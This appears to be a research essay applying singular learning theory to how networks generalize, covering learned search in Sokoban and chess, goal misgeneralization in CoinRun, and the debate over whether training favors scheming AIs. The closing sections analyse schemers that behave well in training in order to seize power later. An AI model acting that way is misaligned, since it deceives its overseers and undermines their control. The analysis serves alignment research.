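Past the break-even point, search's advantage grows quickly. With 1,000 situations, the heuristics constrain 50,000 parameters. If each constrained parameter adds 1/2 to λ, then λ is 25,000 for the heuristic network and 5,050 for the search network. With equal loss and a million examples, the λ term favors search by about 276,000 nats.

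Changing the assumptions moves the break-even point.

| Assumption | Break-even number of situations |
|---|---|
| Original count | 202 |
| All heuristics share half of their parameters | 403 |
| Each heuristic needs precision only in its own situation | about 351 |
| Search also needs a world model with 20,000 constrained parameters | 602 |

In the case with sharing, the heuristics have 25 parameters in common, and each adds 25 of its own. For example, rules for jumping over pits and rules for jumping over enemies could use the same detector for the agent's position.

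The row on precision accounts for how often the network uses each parameter. Imprecision in a heuristic that applies in one situation out of 1,000 raises the average loss a thousandth as much as the same imprecision in a parameter that matters in every situation. With K equally common situations, specifying a heuristic's parameter therefore takes about ½ log(n/K) nats instead of ½ log n, ignoring other constants. The figure of 351 is for a million examples. With 1,000 situations, the same correction reduces the advantage of search from 276,000 nats to 103,000.

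A search procedure also has to predict what its actions would do, which requires a world model. If the heuristics use the same model, for example to predict where an enemy will land, it adds the same complexity to both and doesn't affect the comparison. If only search needs it, the break-even point can rise a lot.

Adding a heuristic for a rare situation may raise the free energy overall. At a million examples, a heuristic with 50 parameters adds about 345 nats. If leaving it out raises the loss by 1 nat each time the situation comes up, including it lowers the free energy only if the situation comes up more than about 345 times in those examples.

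Suppose 150 common situations make up 99% of the data and 850 rare ones make up the other 1%. A network with heuristics for only the common situations constrains 7,500 parameters, so its λ is 1,300 lower than that of the search network. The lower λ gives it an advantage of about 18,000 nats, while ignoring the rare situations adds 10,000 nats of loss. The heuristic network is therefore favored by about 8,000 nats, even though there are 1,000 situations in total. Search becomes favored only at about 1.9 million examples. The result depends on how much loss the situations account for as well as how many there are.

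*Simple versus Short* describes a setting in which the complexity measure also includes a bias toward computations that correct their own errors. Counting parameters would not reveal this bias. A search in which each step depends on the previous one might score poorly on this measure unless it could recover from errors.

### Can training reach a search procedure?

Even if search fills more of parameter space, gradient descent may not find it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training improves a network in small steps, so it can reach a solution only by a path along which performance mostly improves. A single heuristic can be useful on its own, whereas much of a search procedure may have to be in place before it helps.

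*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* objects to the idea that networks prefer simple solutions because those solutions fill more of parameter space. It compares an algorithm that needs 20 parameters to be right at once with two circuits that need 10 each and reduce the loss separately. If each parameter had a 1 in 10 chance of being right, guessing all 20 at once would take about 10²⁰ attempts, while guessing the two sets of 10 in turn would take about 2 × 10¹⁰. Gradient descent doesn't guess at random, but it may still learn a solution much more easily if it can build it in parts.

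The post tests the related prediction that networks will learn several solutions to a task if the solutions are about equally complex. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern that had the same label, so a network could classify the image using either one. The network learned both at similar rates.

This result fits the greedy account, but the free energy formula can explain it too. In the post's simplified example, each method gives the correct answer for 90% of images and guesses among ten labels for the rest, so its average loss is 0.23 nats. If the methods fail independently, using both lowers the loss to 0.023. Over 60,000 images, that reduces the total loss by about 12,400 nats. The post puts the effective dimension of each method at roughly 100, so adding the second one raises λ by about 50, which adds only about 550 nats to the free energy. Selection by volume would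 therefore also favor learning both methods.

The post also reports that circuits for modular addition often form in pairs or triples. This would be unlikely if learning were purely greedy, so greedy learning seems to be only part of the explanation.

In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn argues that networks learn a patchwork of local solutions by default because patchworks are plentiful, gradient descent reaches them early, and the loss puts little pressure on the network to change once they fit the data. The last claim conflicts with the volume hypothesis, which implies that noise should eventually move a network from a less degenerate solution to a more degenerate one with equal loss. Networks trained on modular addition do move away from memorization, but Freeborn attributes this partly to weight decay. If the move requires weight decay, degeneracy alone isn't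 enough to cause it in practice.

Running time is another obstacle to general-purpose search. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favor heuristics, because training can work out good responses in advance so the network doesn't have to search for them. A network with a fixed number of layers has a strict time limit. *From SLT to AIT* includes such a limit in its account of learning over programs, where a short program counts only if it finishes within the allowed time and memory. A search procedure may have a very short description and still take too many steps for the network to run. Recurrent networks can run more steps because they reuse the same layers.

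### Fragmented representations

If training strongly favored solutions that use each mechanism only once, trained networks should be well organized internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents a counterexample. Each network in the study takes a pixel's position and outputs its color, so it draws a single picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by selecting ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks with SGD to draw the same skull.

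The outputs matched, but the internal computations were very different. In the evolved network, single weights controlled meaningful features. Changing one weight, for example, made the skull's mouth open smoothly. In an SGD-trained network, similar changes distorted the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD pattern a fractured entangled representation, because the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces and mixes unrelated concepts together. They call the ideal alternative a unified factored representation.

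In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Lehman and Stanley found that the difference affects later learning. They repeatedly retrained networks on part of their input range and tested them on the rest. Networks with unified representations forgot substantially less, as long as the new training was compatible with how they represented the task. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes training with a second loss that rewards regular internal patterns, on the premise that conventional gradient descent tends not to produce them.

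Lehman and Stanley describe unified representations as rare among all the representations that solve a problem. They don't measure this rarity as volume, but it seems to contradict the compression argument that solutions with less duplication have more volume. One possible explanation is that there are many more ways to be fragmented, though that variety has little effect in the invented count. If every situation had ten separate, equally good heuristics, each situation would multiply the number of heuristic solutions by ten, yet at a million examples the break-even point would rise only from 202 to about 203.

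A better explanation is that reusing a mechanism doesn't always free any parameters. Lehman and Stanley use the absolute value of x as an example. Suppose a network computes it as

k · (a · ReLU(x) + b · ReLU(−x)).

The weight k is a unified control, because changing it alters the slope on both sides and keeps the function symmetric. But a and b still have to match, so the weights must satisfy two constraints, ka = 1 and kb = 1, which gives λ = 1. A network without k, which handles each side separately, has the same λ. The unified version has an advantage only if the architecture forces a and b to be equal, which lowers λ to 1/2.

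Search has the same problem. Each situation has to reach the search procedure in a form it can use, and the connections that do this may constrain parameters of their own. If they constrained ten parameters per situation, the break-even point in the invented count would rise from 202 to about 253. If they constrained 50, the search network would never break even.

### Learned search in games

Some architectures provide this reuse automatically. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a recurrent network that learned the game by reinforcement learning without a built-in model of its rules. The network applies the same small sets of weights, called kernels, to every square of the board, so a kernel that extends a plan by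 one square has to be learned only once.

The network plans as follows.

1. It marks possible moves near boxes and targets. A high value in what Taufeeque and colleagues call a path channel means that a box or the agent should move in a particular direction from that square.
2. Kernels extend these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
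4. When two routes compete, the one with the higher value suppresses the other.

Erasing the memory in all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it in the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%, while erasing it in 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four more networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had also found that an agent of this type forms internal plans that affect its actions.

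Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. The evidence that the network builds and revises plans is strong, but its objective is less clearly separate from its search. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, yet the path channels don't record how long a route is. The network tends to choose shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner. Part of the network's objective is therefore built into its search, whereas the invented count was based on a search procedure with a separate goal pointer.

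Search and heuristics can conflict in a chess network. Jenner and colleagues found that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended that analysis to longer plans and alternative moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the top choice at a middle layer was the winning move, but the final output was a different move.

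The researchers collected 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles and repeated the tests for look-ahead. The network still represented the winning line, and interfering with that representation still affected its output. In 87.3% of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the network's activations to counteract its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

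Sandmann and colleagues think the preference for safety is a sensible generalization from ordinary games. As in the count with rare situations, the preference might survive training because an exception for unusual sacrifices takes extra parameters and lowers the average loss only slightly if caution is usually right. Sandmann and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results show that finding a search procedure inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

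These networks fit Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' expectation that learned programs will often resemble "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics". Such a mixture could also have a lower free energy than search or heuristics alone, if search handled the varied situations and a few heuristics handled the common ones with little added complexity.

None of these works appears to compare λ between search-based and heuristic networks, and perhaps no one has yet. Sokoban would be a good setting for the comparison. Researchers could train the same architecture on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels and use the path-channel test to identify which networks plan. They could then estimate λ for each network on its own training levels, using the same sampler settings. If the compression argument is right, λ should rise steeply with the number of training levels for networks that rely on heuristics and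 plateau for those that search.

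## Why can complexity on the training data leave behavior elsewhere undetermined?

The Sokoban comparison would measure λ on each network's own training levels, so its results would apply only to levels of that kind. A parameter that affects the output only on other inputs doesn't change the training loss, so it adds nothing to λ. Two networks with the same λ can therefore behave differently on those inputs. Joar Skalse has also argued that a low λ doesn't guarantee a simple function. Lucius Bushnaq has proved an error bound that covers new inputs, but the bound doesn't determine which goal a network learns.

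### Parameters that training never tests

As Forré pointed out in his comment on Skalse's essay, λ depends partly on the data distribution, so changing that distribution can change λ even if the network stays the same.

Suppose solution A has two parameters, w and a, and its excess loss on the training data is w². The parameter a affects the output only on inputs that never occur in training, such as CoinRun levels where the coin has moved. Solution B also has two parameters, but both affect its excess training loss, which is w₁² + w₂². B uses the same mechanism for training inputs and new ones, so it behaves well everywhere. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 for A and 1 for B.

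With a million examples, the λ term favors A by ½ × 13.8 = 6.9 nats, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. If the prior is uniform from −1 to 1 for every parameter, an exact calculation gives odds of about 1,130 to 1. The posterior for a is still uniform from −1 to 1, because no example contains evidence about a.

If a network in A behaves well on new inputs only when a is within 0.01 of zero, 1% of A's networks behave well, both before and after training. Including B raises the posterior probability of good behavior to about 1.1%. More data of the same kind would bring it closer to 1%, because the odds against B would grow and the data would still not constrain a. λ can't identify the well-behaved networks within A, because it is 1/2 for every value of a.

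Gradient descent would leave *a* at its starting value because the gradient with respect to *a* is always zero. Weight decay would shrink *a* toward zero, which helps only if zero is the right value. If *a* connects the coin's position to the agent's movement, for example, the agent ignores the coin when *a* is zero.

Few parameters in a real network are as isolated as the parameter a. The weights attached to blank pixels in Scherlis and Belrose's digit classifier are nearly as isolated, but a network processes most new inputs largely with weights that training has constrained. If the same mechanism handles both training inputs and new ones, its complexity on the training data may indicate something about its behavior elsewhere, but λ doesn't measure how much of the mechanism the two kinds of input share.

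Adding revealing inputs to the training data constrains a. If these inputs make up a small share α of the data, A's excess loss becomes roughly w² + αa². The table gives the result for a million examples.

| Share α | Expected revealing examples | λ of A | Probability that a is within 0.01 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 1 | 11% |
| 0.02 | 20,000 | 1 | 95% |

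λ jumps to 1 as soon as α is above zero, even if the dataset will almost certainly contain no revealing example. The probability of good behavior depends on how many such examples there are. Langosco and colleagues also found that randomizing the coin in 2% of levels made a large difference, but the numbers in this example are invented, so the match is a coincidence.

Nobody has a formula like this for a trained network. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a version of the CoinRun case as an open problem. In this version, a two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play, and the coin's position is random in a fraction ε of episodes. The problem is to calculate the probability, over random starting weights, that the network follows the proxy in a state where the two goals conflict. The answer should depend on ε, the network's width, and how the inputs are encoded.

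### Skalse's polynomials

The free parameter a is a problem for λ as a guide to new inputs. Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* also questions the link between λ and simplicity. Singular learning theory favors solutions with low λ, and some readers take this to mean that it favors simple functions, which tend to generalize well. Skalse argues that this doesn't follow, because λ depends on how parameters map to functions. His example is a model with 15 parameters,

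f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴,

and a single data point, f(1) = 1. The constant function 1 fits this point, and so do x, x², x³ and x⁴. The constant is the simplest of these, but Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lowest λ, since more directions around it seemed to leave the function unchanged. If so, the model would be biased toward complicated functions. He added that the same construction works with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points.

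The calculation doesn't support his claim about this polynomial. With one data point, the loss depends only on f(1), and changing θ₁ always changes f(1) at the same rate. The loss near any solution is the square of a single coordinate, so λ is 1/2 for all five functions. They also lie on one connected surface of perfect fits. But they give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 at x = 2, and λ gives no reason to expect one value over another.

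Measuring λ over many values of x makes each of the five coefficients a separate constraint. By the rule for products of powers, each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, whether it has to be 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for all five functions. Only the multiplicity differs, and at the most degenerate points it is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which favors the constant. Murfet had replied to Skalse that he wasn't sure which function had the lower learning coefficient.

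Skalse's general point holds even though his example fails. Murfet agreed that one can build a model in which the more complicated function has the lower λ. Lau and colleagues' one-parameter mixture of a simple function and a lookup table is such a model.

Murfet's main reply was that λ measures how much information it takes to refine a parameter within one particular model, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Skalse answered that this difference was his point, because a measure that can diverge from ordinary simplicity doesn't by itself support conclusions about generalization. He considers it a type error to say that a function has a low λ without specifying the architecture.

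Jesse Hoogland, another researcher in singular learning theory, objected that the polynomial has essentially the same symmetries at every point, while neural networks also have local ones. For example, the graph of a ReLU network with one input and one output is a line with bends in it. If two neighboring segments line up, the bend between them disappears, and its hidden position can move anywhere between the next bends without changing the function. A function with fewer visible bends leaves more of this freedom, so it has a lower λ than others the same network can represent. Skalse thought this was probably true of neural networks, but noted that it depends on the parameterization.

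By the end of the discussion, Skalse and Murfet agreed on a lot. Skalse called his own polynomial example pathological and said that low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks. Murfet conceded that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalize well, and that some introductions had given readers the wrong impression. He had met people at a Berkeley meeting who believed the theory had settled this question. Both expected the theory to be more useful for studying abrupt changes during training.

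They still disagreed about where to look for an explanation. Skalse wanted to study the map from parameters to functions, and thought it fairly likely that architecture strongly affects whether a model learns goal-directed behavior. Hoogland suggested that the loss landscape might already contain all the relevant information. Skalse's position is stronger for behavior on new inputs, because the loss landscape w² is the same whatever a does outside the training data.

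Another commenter partly connected volume to simplicity. One can describe a function by specifying the architecture and then the region of parameter space that computes the function. If that region fills a share 2^(−k) of parameter space, locating it takes about k bits. A function that fills a large share must therefore have a short description, as long as the architecture is simple. This argument doesn't apply to Lau and colleagues' mixture, because its architecture contains the whole lookup table.

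The converse, that a simple function fills a large share of parameter space, can fail. For instance, a feedforward network can't easily express a simple function that needs a loop. The volume argument about goals relies on the converse to conclude that a simple goal fills a lot of parameter space. The padding argument establishes the converse for programs, but nobody has established it for neural networks in general.

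### Equal performance with different mechanisms

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, writing about AI safety, argue that networks with the same training performance can compute their answers in different ways, and that these differences cause them to generalize differently. If so, tests on familiar inputs can't establish that a system is safe in new situations.

Their main mathematical example uses the tradeoff between loss and λ to compare a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that has lower loss. They worry that training could stop before the tradeoff favors the aligned solution, especially if human values require many exceptions and a simple shortcut fits most of the data.

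The parameter a poses a harder problem because, in solution A, the networks with a = 0 and a = 1 have exactly the same training loss. No number of further training examples of the same kind will separate them. More data helps against a shortcut that makes mistakes in training, but ruling out one that makes none requires a different kind of data.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call for interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, to have a mathematical foundation that draws on Bayesian statistics and other fields. This foundation would connect a network's internal structure to how it generalizes. Estimates of λ could help by indicating that two networks with equal loss solve a task differently, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues don't claim that λ can detect every such difference.

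A network from solution A with a = 0 behaves as well as solution B on new inputs, though its λ is lower. Two networks from A with different values of a have the same λ but behave differently. A difference in λ is therefore a reason to examine two networks more closely, but an equal λ doesn't show that they will behave alike.

Researchers could also estimate λ on other inputs, such as levels with the coin moved, to see how tightly those inputs constrain the weights, including a. But anyone who has such levels can test the agent's goal more directly by running the agent on them and watching where it goes. It is harder to check the agent's behavior on inputs that nobody has thought to collect.

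Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that practical testing may be enough, since machine learning has advanced this far with little theory. They respond that engineers also built steam engines by trial and error, until higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary. The analogy is a reason to develop a theory, but it doesn't show that singular learning theory in its current form is the right one.

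### An error bound that covers new inputs

Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* drops the assumption that all inputs come from one distribution. He considers a Bayesian learner that predicts a yes-or-no label for each input, then receives the actual label and updates its posterior. The inputs can come from any source in any order. The rule that produces labels from inputs must stay fixed but can be probabilistic. The prior is uniform over a box in parameter space.

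Let w* be any network in the box. Over N predictions, the learner's expected total error, measured in bits, is at most

C(w*, ε) + Nε + the total expected error of w*,

where ε is a tolerance that one can choose freely. C(w*, ε) is the post's description length, in bits, for the function of w*. It counts only the networks whose log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε on every possible input, so if they fill a share s of the prior's volume, C is −log₂ s.

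The proof is short.

1. The learner's total error is −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the whole sequence of labels, which is an average over all the networks in the prior.
2. Keeping only the networks close to w* can't increase this probability, so the remainder is a lower bound.
3. Each of these networks gives the sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives it, and together they make up a share 2^(−C) of the prior. The learner's probability is therefore at least 2^(−C−Nε) times that of w*. Taking −log₂ and averaging over the possible labels gives the bound.

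For example, suppose that w* predicts perfectly and that matching its function means fixing 100 parameters, each to within a fraction ε of its range. Then C is 100 · log₂(1/ε), so a smaller ε raises C but lowers Nε. For a million predictions, the sum of the two is smallest when ε is about 0.00014, which makes C 1,276 bits and Nε 144 bits. The total error is therefore at most 1,420 bits, or 0.0014 bits per prediction on average.

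### Why the volume is smaller

The volume in Bushnaq's bound is smaller than the corresponding volume in singular learning theory. The singular learning theory volume includes every network whose predictions are close to correct on average over the training distribution. Bushnaq's includes only networks whose predictions are close to those of w* on every input the learner might encounter. If w* fits the training data perfectly, the larger volume contains all of these networks and many others.

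The reference network is solution A, with w = 0 and a = 0. Suppose that w changes the log-probabilities on training inputs by |w| and raises the average training loss by w², while a changes only the log-probabilities on new inputs, by |a|. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the usual measure allows w to be within 0.01 of zero and places no limit on a. The allowed region is 1% of the square from −1 to 1, so specifying it takes 6.6 bits. Bushnaq's measure requires both parameters to be within 10⁻⁴ of zero. That region is 10⁻⁸ of the square, so specifying it takes 26.6 bits.

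Half of those 26.6 bits specify a, which the usual measure doesn't include. The other half specify w, which takes twice as many bits as before because log-probabilities change in proportion to w, while the average loss changes with the square of w. A low λ on the training data can therefore greatly understate the information needed to specify a network's behavior everywhere.

Excluding inputs that will never occur can tighten the bound. Bushnaq's example is an image classifier that will never receive images above a certain brightness. For CoinRun, one could include every level the game can generate, with the coin in any position. Including only the training levels would make C smaller but would also put coin-seeking and end-seeking agents back in the same region.

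### Why the bound doesn't identify the goal

The bound limits the total error but not where the errors occur. In the example with 1,420 bits, the average error per prediction is tiny, but the bound alone still allows perfect predictions on all but 142 inputs and an error of 10 bits on each of the rest. An error of 10 bits means giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If the 142 inputs are the ones where the coin has moved, the learner could be almost certain of the wrong action every time the goals conflict.

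The same bound applies to both goals. Suppose a coin-seeking network takes 1,000 bits to specify and an end-seeking one takes 990, and both fit every training level. Leaving out the tolerance, the learner's total error is at most about 1,000 bits if later labels reward reaching the coin and about 990 if they reward reaching the end. Both bounds hold for the same learner, even though it can't follow both goals when they conflict.

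If the posterior favored the end-seeking networks by 2¹⁰ to 1, the learner would predict that the agent runs past the coin in the first revealing level. If the correct label was to get the coin, this mistake would add about 10 bits of loss, well within the bound. The label would then shift the learner toward coin-seeking, so a few such levels might be enough to correct it.

A deployed network usually doesn't get this correction. Its weights often stay fixed, and it may never be given the right answer, so it can make the same mistake in every new level. Bushnaq's bound covers a learner that continues to update, so it is more relevant to how quickly a system could recover from a shift than to what the system does when the shift first happens.

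### What remains unproved

The bound would be more informative about goals if C were small for every goal that a short program can express. Bushnaq states two conjectures about how networks relate to programs.

The first is that a learner over programs can do nearly as well as any network, with a penalty of C(w*, ε) plus the number of bits needed to describe the architecture. He expects something like this to be true because an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can simulate a network. The second is that a learner over networks can do nearly as well as any program, with a penalty of the program's length plus the number of bits needed to specify a computer within the network. He thinks this is false for many architectures, and has not proved it for those that can simulate a computer.

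The volume argument about goals needs something like the second conjecture, which would guarantee that a goal with a short program isn't too hard to specify in a network. Even then, the bits needed beyond the program's length could determine which goal the network learns. If specifying a computer within the network took 1,000 bits, the conjecture would allow a goal whose program is 10 bits longer than another's to take fewer bits to specify in the network.

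*From SLT to AIT* also leaves open how to measure C in practice. Bushnaq asks whether C grows in proportion to log(1/ε) for small tolerances ε, with a constant that plays the role of λ, and whether the noisy sampler used to estimate λ could also estimate C. The sampler would need a substantial change, because it averages the loss over inputs researchers already have, while C depends on the single input where two networks differ most.

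## Can volume rank goals that behave alike in training?

In principle, volume can rank two goals that produce the same behavior in training, but the learning coefficient, λ, helps only if the goals require different mechanisms inside the network. If they differ only in a setting that training never tests, λ is the same for both, and the goal with the larger share of the prior is more probable. Classes of goals are harder to rank because a class with many members can have a large total volume even if each member fills little of parameter space. This problem is central to a dispute over whether AI systems might behave well in training for ulterior reasons.

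### Separate and connected solutions

A hypothetical, simplified CoinRun agent picks a target and plans a route to it. It aims for the coin if a weight s is above 0.5 and for the end of the level otherwise. In training the coin is always at the end, so every value of s gives the same behavior and the same loss.

These agents all lie on one line in parameter space, and λ is constant along it. If the initial value of s is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 31% of the agents seek the coin and 69% seek the end. As with the free parameter a in the previous section, gradient descent doesn't change s, even with more training levels of the same kind, but weight decay can. If weight decay shrinks s to a tenth of its initial value, only the roughly 1 in 3.5 million agents that started with s above 5 still seek the coin.

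In a different design, the end-seeking agent has no coin detector and just runs right. Turning it into a coin-seeking agent means building a detector, and a half-built one could send the agent to the wrong place and raise the training loss. The two goals are then separate solutions, and λ can differ between them. If their losses are equal and we ignore the constant terms, the solution whose λ is lower by Δλ is favored by odds of n^Δλ to 1 after n examples.

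Two goals connected by a low-loss path can have different λ. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero on both axes, which meet at the origin, but away from the origin λ is 1/2 on the axis w₁ = 0 and 1/4 on the axis w₂ = 0. λ stays the same along a path only if the loss rises equally fast around every point on it.

Researchers could look for such a path by retraining a coin-seeking agent to run to the end on levels with a moved coin, while keeping its loss on the original levels low throughout. If this worked, it would show that the goals are connected. Failure would be weaker evidence that they are not, since the search might have missed a path. Real networks may also fall between two goals. For example, most of the transformers that Li and colleagues trained on parentheses followed neither rule closely.

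### Adding up a class of goals

The probability that a network has a goal from some class is the sum of the probabilities of the goals in that class. If one goal has 5% of the posterior and 95 others have 1% each, the first is the most probable single goal, but a network will usually have one of the others.

Suppose a class contains M separate solutions, each with a λ that is Δλ higher than the λ of a single competing solution. If the losses and constant terms are equal, the class's total posterior weight is M · n^(−Δλ) times that of the competing solution. The two weights are equal when M = n^Δλ.

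| Extra λ of each member | Members needed at n = 10,000 | Members needed at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 10²⁰ | 10³⁰ |

With an extra λ of 5, the class needs about 10³⁰ members at a million examples. This number grows with the data while the class stays the same size, so more data favors the rival. The members also have to be separate. Different values of a free parameter within one connected solution don't count as extra members, because that solution's volume already includes them.

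If λ varies within a class, the members with the lowest values can outweigh all the rest. For example, a class might contain 10²⁰ goals whose λ is 5 higher than the rival's and one goal whose λ equals the rival's. With a million training examples, the 10²⁰ goals together have one ten-billionth of the rival's weight, while the one remaining goal has the same weight as the rival. A large class therefore gains weight mostly because it has more chances to include a goal with a low λ.

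Each solution also has identical copies, because the hidden units in a layer can be reordered. The copies don't affect a comparison between solutions that have equally many, but a solution that uses more units has more copies. In a layer of 1,000 units, a solution that needs eleven of them has 990 times as many copies as one that needs ten. This hardly offsets the posterior weight lost by needing the extra unit. In the earlier example of a unit with 100 inputs, needing the unit raised λ from 1/2 to 50, which reduces the posterior weight by a factor of 10²⁹⁷ at a million examples.

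### The dispute over counting arguments

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether training could produce a schemer, an AI that does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. An AI could follow this plan whether it wants as many paperclips as possible or as many staples. An AI that does well without such a plan needs a more specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, such an AI has to want gold coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself.

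Many more goals therefore seem compatible with scheming than with doing well for other reasons. Under what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, it follows directly that SGD will probably select a schemer. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, though he admits it is unprincipled. In this version, the many ways to become a schemer make the possibility worth taking seriously unless there is reason to expect otherwise.

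Carlsmith doubts the strict version of the argument because SGD might favor one whole class. If Bob's neighborhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't infer much about where he ate, because he might prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith also notes that the space of goals may be infinite, so the argument needs a measure instead of a literal count.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples perfectly. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to most other problems. Counting them would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but it generalized.

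They also cite poisoned networks from Tom Goldstein and colleagues, which fit the training data but did little better than guessing on new data. A plot placed them close to the network that SGD found, but this is weak evidence of closeness because the plot shows a very high-dimensional space in only two dimensions. The existence of the poisoned networks still shows that SGD doesn't pick evenly from all the functions that fit the training data.

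Differences in volume support this part of the criticism, because two functions that fit the training data equally well can occupy very different amounts of parameter space. A commenter on the essay similarly argued that many strange rules would fit CoinRun levels in which the coin occasionally moves, but agents trained on those levels mostly went for the coin.

The criticism is weaker against an argument that counts parameter settings. Another commenter, building on a reply by Evan Hubinger, argued that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. A specification that says "the goal is", followed by whatever bits are in memory, is shorter than one that names helpfulness. The shorter specification is also compatible with many goals, because the remaining bits can take any values, as in the padding argument. Counting in this way doesn't predict that networks fail to generalize.

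Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, in which "a random chord" of a circle is ambiguous in the same way as "a random goal". The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we choose its endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle.

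"A random network" is less ambiguous, because training draws its starting weights from a particular distribution. This gives the counting argument a definite measure, but it doesn't account for how training then changes the weights. The 2026 post accepts random weights as a reasonable starting point and compares them to random DNA. Perhaps very few of the genomes that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse produce legs, yet evolution readily selects for legs. The volume hypothesis would close this gap between random and trained networks, but only if it holds for the kind of training in question.

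### Could scheming have a lower learning coefficient?

Volume also makes the counting argument more precise. Suppose ten parameters specify an AI's goal, and each adds 1/2 to λ if training constrains it. If an AI does well because of what it wants, changing its goal would hurt its training performance, so training constrains all ten parameters. A schemer would do well whatever its final goal, so training leaves all ten free. Other things equal, the schemer's λ is lower by 5, which gives odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 in its favor at a million examples. In Carlsmith's toy example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like, which is also about 10³⁰.

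But a schemer also has to work out that good behavior serves its goal, and keep checking whether it is time to stop. If this extra reasoning constrains ten additional parameters, the schemer's advantage disappears. If it constrains 100, the schemer's λ is higher by 45, and the odds against it are 10²⁷⁰ to 1. No one has measured either number of parameters, so we don't know whether the schemer's λ is higher or lower.

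The ten parameters also have to be free to change without affecting anything else. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce a separate "goal slot", because a network that could switch to any goal would have to keep information that its current goal doesn't need. They think a network is more likely to learn many heuristics, which people may then describe as a goal. If the same weights produced both the goal and the good behavior in training, changing the goal would usually raise the loss, and few weights would be free. Carlsmith also thinks goals and capabilities will quite likely be tangled together.

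If the goal parameters are free, a schemer's goal may change during training. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the objection that the goal could "float around", since any other goal that motivates scheming would lead to the same behavior. An AI that behaved well to protect its goal of making paperclips might end up wanting staples. The freedom that gives scheming more volume therefore makes it a less reliable way to preserve any particular goal, which weakens the motive to scheme.

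Carlsmith doesn't consider a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ decisive. If each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps would overcome it, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. However, a step can select between two goals only if training responds to some difference between them. Such a difference exists if a schemer's extra reasoning slows it down or uses capacity that could earn more reward. If the two goals have equal loss, only other pressures such as weight decay can select between them.

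Belrose and Pope suggest other biases against scheming. They argue that deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to learn. They also argue that networks favor functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer has to change its behavior abruptly when it sees an opportunity. These biases could plausibly give scheming less volume or a higher λ. But Belrose and Pope discuss them only briefly, and they conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1%. The weakness of the counting argument doesn't justify a number that low without better evidence about these biases.

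Murfet told Filan that he thought both sides were correct in some sense. He considered simplicity arguments a reasonable motive for experiments, but said people may have become too worried given how little anyone understands about the bias of SGD. He also objected to using description length in place of λ, because λ can favor redundant computations that tolerate errors.

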